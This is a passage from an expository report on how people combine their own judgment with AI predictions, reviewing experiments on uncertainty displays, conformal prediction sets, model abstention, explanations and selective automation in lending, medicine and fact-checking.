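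It helps to know where the information came from. Car dealers sometimes tell an underwriter things that help a buyer get credit, but they want to sell the car, and loan applicants want the loan. The suppliers in the slider experiment could also learn from a customer's orders and past payments, which are harder to fake than a reassuring story. They would lose their own money if they were wrong.

An officer who is learning about borrowers should also sometimes discover things that count against them. The suppliers used their discretion to cut some credit limits and raise others. The Chinese loan officers set a lower limit than the AI had recommended for at least a quarter of the loans in the sample, but they reportedly almost never rejected an applicant the AI had approved. The AI may have been so strict that they seldom needed to, but half-hour conversations that almost never reveal a reason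 to refuse someone are probably not very searching.

A lender can test whether its officers' notes predict repayment by comparing borrowers with the same model score and loan terms. If borrowers with a note about family support repay no more often than those without one, the note should not justify a larger loan. The lender should run this check separately for each officer, and again whenever it changes how it pays them. Checking whether officers are right to refuse people is more expensive, because the lender would have to lend to some of them.

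## Whether showing the model's uncertainty helps

Showing people how uncertain a model is can help them reject wrong advice, but in experiments the improvements are modest and people sometimes make new mistakes. An uncertainty display cannot show that the model is missing a decisive fact, because the model calculates its uncertainty from the data it has.

If the table in Meehl's example had put Professor Glotz's chance of going to the movies at 99 percent instead of 90, the broken leg would still lower it to about 17 percent. High confidence means that cases with the same data nearly always turn out the same way, but this case may differ in a way the data do not record.

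A doctor can also easily mistake a model's low confidence for proof that her own observation is right, when it is only a reason to look for other evidence.

### What different displays show

Designers can show uncertainty in at least six ways.

| Display | What someone with contrary evidence learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often the model is wrong in general | Whether this is one of those cases |
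| Probability for this case | The starting odds | Which facts the figure already includes |
| Coarse signal, such as red, yellow or green | Which side of a cut-off the case falls on | How close it is to the cut-off |
| Set of possible answers | Which answers the model's data have not ruled out | Which of them is likeliest |
| Warning that the case is unlike the training data | That the model's figure may not apply | Whether the figure is too high or too low |
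| Abstention | That she has to decide without the model | Which answer the model leaned toward |

Of the six displays, a calibrated probability is the most useful for someone applying the odds rule. But she also needs to know which inputs the model used, and none of the six shows that.

There is little direct evidence on warnings about unusual cases. The closest is the earlier finding that a short educational intervention improved people's predictions for outliers. Such warnings are also limited, because software can only detect that a case is unusual from the data it receives. If a patient's recorded values are all ordinary, the software will not give a warning, even if the doctor can see something very unusual about the patient.

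### Telling people how often the model is wrong

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. They asked 175 university students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested a label for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

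The researchers told one group of students that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 percent were correct, and told a third nothing about accuracy. On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, the students' error rates were 13, 20 and 29 percent respectively. Only the gap between the "20 percent wrong" group and the uninformed group was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The experiment therefore does not establish that "20 percent wrong" works better than "80 percent correct". Neither message noticeably hurt performance when the AI was right, though the task was so easy that students rarely made mistakes on those samples.

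Knowing the error rate was not enough to prevent mistakes. The uninformed students made the most mistakes, even though they later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 percent of the time, which was closer to the truth (17 percent) than either of the other groups' estimates.

An overall figure also doesn't show where the errors are. This AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and never wrong about the others, so its chance of being wrong was not 20 percent for any sample. A student who noticed the pattern could have avoided every error, while one who became slightly more suspicious of everything would have avoided only some.

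In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In one, people who saw the warning made errors on about 17 percent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30 percent for people who did not. In the other, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Although all the evidence was on the screen, the two groups with AI advice got 32 and 35 percent of these samples wrong, compared with 4 percent for people working without AI.

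The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers turned the AI off, people who had not seen the warning still made errors on 24 percent of such samples, clearly more than the 6 percent among people who had never had AI advice. People who had seen the warning made errors on 15 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups' rates.

### Confidence colors for individual cases

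The later ChatGPT trial tested adding confidence signals to the advice for each case. Its registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, describes a plan to enroll about 50 physicians in Pakistan who had completed at least ten hours of training on language models. Each physician reviews six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

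A randomly chosen group also sees an "accuracy anchor", which gives the model's baseline accuracy, and a color-coded signal of confidence in the recommendation for that case. Because this group always sees both, the trial cannot separate their effects.

The benefit in a hospital would depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a display leads physicians to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, physicians reject 10 more wrong ones and 2 or 3 more right ones for every 100 recommendations they receive. If only 5 percent are wrong, they reject 1 more wrong one and almost 5 more right ones.

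Red signals would also be less reliable if the model were rarely wrong, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false.

The colors also have to flag the model's real mistakes. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial cannot show how well such signals would catch errors ChatGPT makes on its own. If the model is wrong because nobody entered a crucial symptom, its confidence may still be high and the signal green.

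### When a yes-or-no answer works better than a probability

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that showing a coarse signal instead of a probability can improve the decisions of people who use probabilities badly. A perfect reasoner would never prefer the coarse signal, because it contains less information.

Suppose a loan officer thinks an application looks weak, and the AI gives the applicant a 55 percent chance of repaying on time. If she gives the AI too little weight, she will refuse the loan. If the software shows only that the chance is above 50 percent, she may approve it, because that could mean anything up to 100 percent and so seems like stronger support than 55. The less precise message is still true, and it can correct her mistake by hiding how close the case was. She would approve an applicant with a 95 percent chance whichever message she saw.

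Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged simplified versions of real applications, ten under each of five conditions. They earned a bonus for every correct decision, and wrongly approving a loan cost them as much as wrongly refusing one.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
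| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

The 50 percent cut-off gave the best results and was about 7 percent faster than showing the full probability. The other two cut-offs were no better than showing the probability, so simplicity alone does not explain the improvement. This matters for red, yellow and green displays because designers may choose the boundaries without considering when the decision should change.

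According to their theory, the best cut-off is close to the point at which someone who had only the AI's score should change the decision. Here that point was 50 percent, because both kinds of error were equally serious. The result holds only if small changes in the cut-off have little effect on who follows the recommendation, and the people who follow it have evidence typical of everyone's. The second condition is less likely to hold if the officers' own evidence is strong and varied.

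The experiment suited the argument well because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not. Always following the AI would have been right in 82 percent of cases, so even with the best display, the specialists recovered only part of the accuracy they lost by using their own judgment. The yes-or-no signal is therefore mainly useful where a person has to make the final decision for legal or practical reasons.

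Hiding the exact score could do harm when the person using it has private information. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant has just lost his job, which is four times as common among people who default as among similar people who repay. By the odds rule, a 55 percent chance of repayment should fall to 23 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 83 percent. She should refuse an applicant who scored 55 and approve one who scored 95, but she can't tell them apart if she knows only that both scored above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong have planned experiments with private information to test how far their result extends.

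The evidence is also mixed where people lack such an advantage. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), coarse signals did no better than full probabilities. The participants were online workers doing a different task, so it isn't clear which result would apply to doctors or judges.

### Sets of possible answers

A model can also return several possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to include so that the set contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 80 percent. It works with an opaque model because it needs only the model's outputs. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which a hospital could apply as follows.

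1. **Hold out cases with known answers.** The hospital sets aside nine past patients with breathing trouble whose diagnoses it knows.
2. **Score them.** Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means a bad miss. Suppose the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. **Choose a cut-off.** For a rate of 80 percent, the hospital multiplies 0.8 by the number of patients plus one. This gives 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70.
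4. **Return every answer that passes.** For a new patient, the software lists each diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30 percent.

Suppose the model gives a new patient a 50 percent chance of pneumonia, 35 percent of heart failure, 12 percent of chronic lung disease and 3 percent of a blood clot in the lung. The set is pneumonia and heart failure. If the model had put pneumonia at 90 percent, the set would contain only pneumonia, so a larger set usually means more uncertainty. A higher target rate also makes sets larger. For a target rate of 90 percent, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.90, and the set for the original probabilities would also include chronic lung disease.

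The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, his score is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. Eight of those places fall within the cut-off. (A real hospital would use far more than nine patients, since the rate it gets in practice can vary a lot with so few.)

This 80 percent guarantee is an average over patients, so the chance that a particular patient's diagnosis is in the set may be higher or lower. Out of 100 patients, the sets might include the correct diagnosis for 72 of 80 typical patients but only 8 of 20 unusual ones. The overall rate would still be 80 percent, but the rate for unusual patients would be 40 percent. If the new patients differ as a group from the held-out ones, even the average can fall below 80 percent.

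The guarantee also doesn't account for what only the doctor knows. Suppose she sees that the patient has one swollen leg, which can be a sign of a clot, and the model did not use that fact. If the sign is 40 times as common in similar patients with a clot in the lung as in those without one, the chance of a clot in the lung rises from 3 percent to about 55 percent, making it the most likely diagnosis even though the set left it out.

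She could not do this calculation from the set alone, because it does not include the model's probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not specify a single best way for a decision maker to use such a set.

### Do the sets help people?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized trial with online participants on three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task.

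On all three tasks, participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three. This is good evidence that people can use the information in a set's size. However, no group saw only the model's best answer, which was correct 83, 67 and 91 percent of the time on the three tasks, so the trial does not show that a set is better than an ordinary recommendation. Cresswell and colleagues point out that earlier research by Babbar and colleagues made that comparison, but with images chosen partly to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong.

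*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large image-labeling experiment in which people were more accurate with smaller prediction sets, except when the images were very easy. They also did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer.

That restriction makes sense when the person and the model look at the same picture and the model is good at ruling answers out. It would be dangerous for the doctor who has noticed the swollen leg, because it would prevent her from diagnosing a clot. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a method that may suit her better. The person first lists the answers she considers possible. The software then combines her list with the model's evidence, with a safeguard to limit how often it removes a correct answer from her list.

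### When the model declines to answer

Software can also hide a prediction that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the professional. Developers often assume that she will then decide as she would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

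The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition. After three cases without AI, they saw six with it. In three of those six, the software had marked at least one prediction for withholding. One group saw the marked predictions anyway, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, along with any predictions for the patient's other conditions.

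The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the software had marked for withholding. About 89 percent of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

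Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. Overall accuracy was still 7 points lower than without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it could have been either positive or negative. Users of prescribing software seem to treat the absence of an alert as clearance in much the same way. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other diagnoses. Fatigue could also have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first, but it would not easily explain why only one kind of error increased.

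Experience with decision-support software may help. Among clinicians who had used such software before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Abstention would probably work less well in a real hospital. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to make the software withhold every wrong prediction. Deployed software doesn't have those diagnoses and would have to rely on signs such as the model's own uncertainty. It would tend to withhold uncertain predictions and show confident ones, including those that are wrong because the model lacks something the doctor can see.

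## Which explanations help people catch a wrong output

Unlike an uncertainty display, an explanation can sometimes show that a model lacks a decisive fact. In one experiment, telling people which inputs a model used made their predictions much more accurate. In another, people evaluating loan applications were better at choosing when to override the model if they could see the main reasons for its output. But many explanations make people accept advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

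### What each kind of explanation lets people check

Designers can explain an output in at least five ways, and each lets the user check something different.

| Explanation | What the user can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs the model uses | Whether the model could have taken her observation into account | How much each input counts |
| The inputs that mattered most for this output | Whether those values are right, and whether they fit the recommendation | How the model combined them |
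| A highlighted region of an image | Whether the region is relevant to the diagnosis | What in that region affected the output |
| Similar past cases | Whether those cases really resemble this one, and how they turned out | Whether the output depended on the same similarities |
| A written rationale | Whether its facts are true and its argument is sound | Whether that argument had anything to do with the output |

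A highlighted region contains less information than it seems to. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made heat maps by blacking out one small square of an image at a time and recording how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. Squares that changed the score a lot appeared bright. The method ignores whether the score rose or fell, so a bright area may have counted for the answer or against it. On a wrist X-ray, a bright area would also not show whether the output depended on a crack in the bone or on a metal marker beside it.

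Similar past cases can serve the same purpose as the detailed track record described earlier. But the software may retrieve only a few, and it can compare cases only on recorded facts.

### Why a rationale may not describe the computation

A written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to read but also the easiest to misinterpret. A language model generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer.

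Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of pneumonia as high mainly because the scan came from a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients. It then explains the rating with a paragraph about a shadow in the left lung. The shadow may be real, and a good doctor might have written the same paragraph. But the rating would stay high if the shadow were removed from the image, and would fall if the scan came from a different hospital.

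An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how little readers can tell from an explanation's text about how a model reached its answer. Some participants saw ChatGPT-5's answers with explanations that human experts had written for an earlier study. Those explanations could not have described ChatGPT-5's computation, yet participants who saw them gave an average trust rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for those who saw rationales generated by ChatGPT-5. The difference was not statistically significant.

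A rationale has to be accurate if a professional uses it to find out what the model has already taken into account. If the doctor in the earlier example reads a rationale that mentions the alarming sign, but the model did not use it, she will leave the risk at 5 percent when it should be 30. If the model did use the sign but the rationale omits it, she will count the sign twice and set the risk too high.

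If she only wants to check an argument about the case, where the rationale came from matters much less. She can catch a false statement about the patient by looking at the patient, whatever the statement's source. But catching it does not prove the diagnosis wrong, because the diagnosis may not have depended on that statement.

### Knowing which inputs the model uses

Feature transparency, the simplest explanation in the table, has some of the best experimental support. It means telling users which inputs a model uses without explaining how it combines them. In the second experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, it reduced participants' prediction error by 25 percent. Describing the algorithm's training data did not significantly help.

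The difference makes sense if people's main problem was naive advice weighting, the habit of giving the algorithm's prediction much the same weight every time. If the store manager running a promotion learns that the algorithm uses past sales, price and season, she can see that it doesn't account for the promotion and add the 40 extra units. Learning that its developers trained it on three years of sales from 200 stores may change how much she trusts it in general, but she still won't know what to do with this week's prediction.

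When a model's output conflicts with a sign a doctor has found, a list of the model's inputs often shows her whether the model already used that sign. The list is less helpful when the model used something related to the sign, such as a blood test, because it does not show how much the two overlap.

A list also cannot show that someone entered the sign incorrectly. To catch that, she needs to see the values recorded for this patient. Glenn Rodríguez never learned how much question 19 counted in his risk assessment, but he could challenge the evaluator's answer because he could see it. Displaying the recorded values next to the output would let professionals do the same, without requiring the maker to disclose a formula.

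People can know what a model leaves out and still not know whether the omitted fact predicts anything. The weaker bail judges seem to have had this problem. In a third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, an intervention that encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34 percent, which suggests that people also need help using that information.

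People may not realize how useful such explanations are. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, that is, to think through how they would use the explanation in each situation that might arise.

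### When a model's reasons do not fit its recommendation

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu tested a fuller kind of explanation in a field experiment on loan applications. Human evaluators worked with an algorithm, using either limited or rich information about the applicant. In each case, some saw the algorithm's rationale, meaning the key factors behind its recommendation, and others did not. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, although the size of the benefit varied across these four conditions.

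In an interview with Arizona State University, Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate, so the benefit came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the rationale made evaluators more likely to override the algorithm when the key factors seemed inconsistent, and those overrides were more likely to improve the decision. It did not make them override the algorithm much more often overall.

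The researchers call this inconsistency "algorithm self-contradiction". In an invented example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a long record of punctual payments among its main factors. An evaluator can see that these are strange reasons for a refusal without understanding the algorithm. She still needs to be careful, because an opaque model may have found a risky combination of facts that each look reassuring. The mismatch is a reason to examine the application, and the rest of the file may explain it.

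When evaluators and the algorithm simply approached decisions differently, they disagreed more but did not make better joint decisions, and too much disagreement made the results worse. For yes-or-no decisions, overriding the algorithm improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Simply approving more people would also have reduced wrongful rejections, but defaults would normally have risen too, so the evaluators seem to have identified some good borrowers whom the algorithm had misjudged.

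The evidence that disclosure helped is stronger than the evidence for why it helped. Wang and colleagues varied whether evaluators saw the rationale, but not whether the rationale contradicted itself. Applications with contradictory factors may have differed in other ways, such as being harder for the algorithm and easier for a person.

### More information about the applicant

Inconsistent reasons are more useful to an evaluator who can investigate them. In a related two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only the explanations. With both, they achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone.

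*1 + 1 > 2?* reports more accurate predictions and smaller gaps between men and women as well as a lower default rate, which suggests that evaluators had not merely become stricter. The explanation seems to have prompted them to reconsider the case, and the additional information gave them new facts, which they connected with others that had been easy to overlook. For instance, an explanation might list frequent changes of address as a reason for refusal, and a fuller file might show that the applicant is a builder who moves from site to site.

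Lu and Zhang found that people contributed most in cases where the facts did not point consistently in one direction. They suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine. This distinction is useful because an organization might otherwise send people the cases in which the model gives a probability near 50 percent. Such a case can be close because the evidence on both sides is ordinary and evenly balanced, and a person may have nothing to add.

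The two loan experiments differ on whether explanations are enough without rich information. In *The Power of Disagreement*, joint decisions beat the algorithm, though the benefit varied by condition. Lu and Zhang found an improvement only when evaluators had both explanations and rich information. Both experiments support giving evaluators a way to follow up on the reasons they see.

Explanations can also lead people to override a recommendation they consider unfair, even if it is a good prediction. In Chan's main experiment, participants became more likely to override the profit-maximizing recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently to avoid learning about such penalties. They avoided explanations less when these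 were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. A lender that pays its officers for repayment should therefore not assume that they will open an optional explanation.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In a later vignette study, Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

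A more recent test also found that image explanations did little to protect people from wrong outputs. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants first judged the images without help, then saw an AI's heat maps, and finally saw its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3 percent confidence.

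On examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy dropped from 66 percent to 58 percent after participants saw the heat maps. It rose to 72 percent after they saw the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62 percent without help, 59 percent with the heat maps and just under 58 percent with the diagnosis, but this decline was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that a heat map can distract people, but it is weak evidence about whether a heat map can help them catch a wrong diagnosis. Participants saw the heat map before they knew the AI's conclusion, so they could not check whether the highlighted area supported it. Many also viewed the X-rays on a phone.

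In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations alongside separate AI assessments for each type of data. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, technical specifications and a recommendation from GPT-5.1. Some also saw two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications, and some saw written explanations. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

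| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With split advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions, shown in the last column. The fullest display raised that share by about 5 points. But the second and third columns show that participants had mostly become more willing to follow the AI. They followed more of its correct advice and caught fewer of its mistakes. Following it more often raised their score because the AI was usually right.

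Splitting the advice did not significantly improve decisions by itself. Explanations did, but they did not measurably change the share of wrong recommendations that participants caught.

Across all four groups, participants overrode 30.5 percent of the recommendations, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time, well above the best group's accuracy.

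The benefit depends on how often the AI is right. At the response rates in the table, the fullest display would lead to worse decisions than the plain recommendation if the AI were right less than about 47 percent of the time. A model that is right in 75 percent of all cases may well fall below that level in cases where a professional can see strong evidence against it. In those cases, an explanation that generally increases acceptance could do harm, even if it improves accuracy overall.

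Agreement between the two separate assessments had the clearest effect. When they agreed, showing them led participants to follow 80 percent of right recommendations, up from 70.8 percent, but to override only 25 percent of wrong ones, down from 37.5 percent. Showing assessments that disagreed changed almost nothing.

Participants had no good reason to find agreement reassuring. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two assessments agreed or not, and both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Treating them as independent confirmation is a form of correlation neglect. But in a deployed system, disagreement might predict errors. Participants could not have known what it meant in this study, because they received no feedback and there was no explanation on the display.

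### Making an answer easy to verify

Fok and Weld proposed in 2024 that explanations help when they make it easier to verify the AI's answer. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. An explanation containing those two numbers would let a person accept a right answer or reject a wrong one without trusting the AI.

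Two of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues fit this hypothesis fairly well. In one, 80 students answered ten difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers, either alone or with one kind of support.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
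|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale generated by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's rationales followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A general increase in trust would have led them to follow more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones, as in the used-car experiment. These students were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60 percent of the time. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the rationale with the text and see where the argument fails.

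The other experiment used visual puzzles in which students worked out the missing panel in a pattern. Students who saw written rationales corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 percent, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Checking a verbal description against an arrangement of shapes takes more work than checking one sentence against another. In a separate study with 27 students, adding an explanation to the AI's answer to such a puzzle made them more confident but no more accurate.

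This is limited support for the hypothesis. Each condition had only 20 students, and the two experiments used different models, explanations and tasks. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors on the LSAT questions, which may be a copying mistake, so it is unclear how reliable the second result is. Even with the best explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers. Also, if ease of checking were all that mattered, the experts' rationales should have helped about as much as the AI's.

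The used-car experiment shows that people can check the facts in an explanation without checking the answer. A participant could easily confirm that a car had low mileage and no visible damage, but that did not settle whether the price was fair. Similarly, a radiographer can see at once that a highlighted region on an X-ray covers a bone and still not know whether the bone is broken.

Loan evaluators could not verify an answer either, since nobody knows when the decision is made whether an applicant will repay. But they could check whether the algorithm's reasons fitted its recommendation, and this apparently helped them choose when to disagree. The hypothesis therefore seems too strict if it requires people to be able to verify the final answer. An explanation may also help by exposing a faulty step, as long as the person has enough information to judge whether the fault matters.

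A list of inputs is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it doesn't help people verify the output. The store manager who learns that the algorithm ignores promotions has no new reason to think that 100 units is right or wrong for an ordinary week, but she now knows to account for promotions herself. When a professional has evidence that the model didn't, a list of inputs may be more useful than any account of the model's reasoning, which can only cover the facts the model had.

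## Procedures for settling a disagreement

An organization can settle some disagreements in advance by deciding which cases a person handles, when they see the model's output, and what they must do if they disagree with it. Letting a model decide some cases alone has good experimental support, at least where people have no private information. Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the output helps less reliably, and hardly anyone has tested what to do once a disagreement arises.

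### Letting the model decide some cases alone

Selective automation lets the model decide some cases by itself and sends the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to divide the cases using V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing that a calibrated AI gives it a probability of x.

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 81 percent chance of being true. Calling it true without asking anyone will be right 81 percent of the time. In general, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the rule is:

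automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise send it to a person

An organization can measure V without knowing why people make mistakes. Overconfidence, carelessness and useful knowledge all affect V, but the rule depends only on their combined effect. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words that probability or which cases the AI handles alone.

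In July 2024, the researchers estimated V with 1,501 American adults, who each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it is right | AI alone is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
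| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 33 to 69 percent probability of being true, and worse outside that range. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 percent probability of being true than when it gave 50 percent.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants and compared the results with what V had predicted.

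| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; a person decides the rest, seeing the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; a person decides the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| A person decides every case, seeing one of three "stoplight" signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| A person decides every case, seeing the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
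| A person decides every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

People who saw the AI's probability for every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone, which was right 73.3 percent of the time. Selective automation, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, did better than either. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people, rather than from combining their opinions on the same statement.

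### Overconfidence in amateurs and professionals

Participants responded too weakly to the AI mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

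The chest X-ray experiment described earlier had the opposite result. Radiologists gave their own evidence almost full weight and heavily discounted the AI's. In the same formula, an exponent of 1 is correct for independent evidence. The fact-checkers' exponents were 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's. A fact-checker whose own evidence justified 70 percent confidence would report about 80 percent if the AI's confidence was 50 percent.

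The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. If so, radiologists need evidence of the AI's accuracy more than evidence of their own mistakes. But this is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks and AIs.

### Better models and private information

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4 percent of statements correctly, and the best combination of Sol and people would reach 86.7 percent. People would still decide 14 percent of the statements, down from 46 percent with GPT-4o, but would be barely more accurate than Sol on those statements. If people instead decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83 percent. These estimates combine Sol's answers with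 the 2024 estimate of V, so they assume that people would respond to Sol as they did to GPT-4o.

This result may not carry over to a hospital or a parole board. The fact-checkers had no private information, since anything they could find on the web was also available to Sol. A doctor who examines a patient may learn something decisive that even a confident model lacks.

Suppose a model is 95 percent confident in its output for each of 1,000 patients and is wrong for 50 of them. If doctors catch 20 of those errors at the bedside and wrongly override 5 correct outputs, they get 965 patients right, 15 more than the model would alone. If they wrongly override 30 correct outputs instead, they get only 940 right, 10 fewer than the model alone, and the hospital should automate. The result depends on the doctors, so a hospital would have to estimate how many errors its own staff catch and how many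 correct outputs they override. It would need to do this with real patients, because written case summaries would leave out the observations that might justify keeping a doctor involved.

Selective automation also sends people the cases in which the model is unsure, whereas Lu and Zhang, in their microloan experiment, suggested leaving borderline cases to the machine. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice should depend on whether the person can learn something new. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o had no web access, so participants could look up what it did not know, but a loan evaluator who has only a file with little information has nothing to look up.

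One safeguard would be to let staff take back an automated case by recording a fact the model does not use. This works only if someone still sees the patient or reads the file.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

When a person makes the decision, she can form her own view before or after seeing the model's output. Seeing the output first may cause anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one receives.

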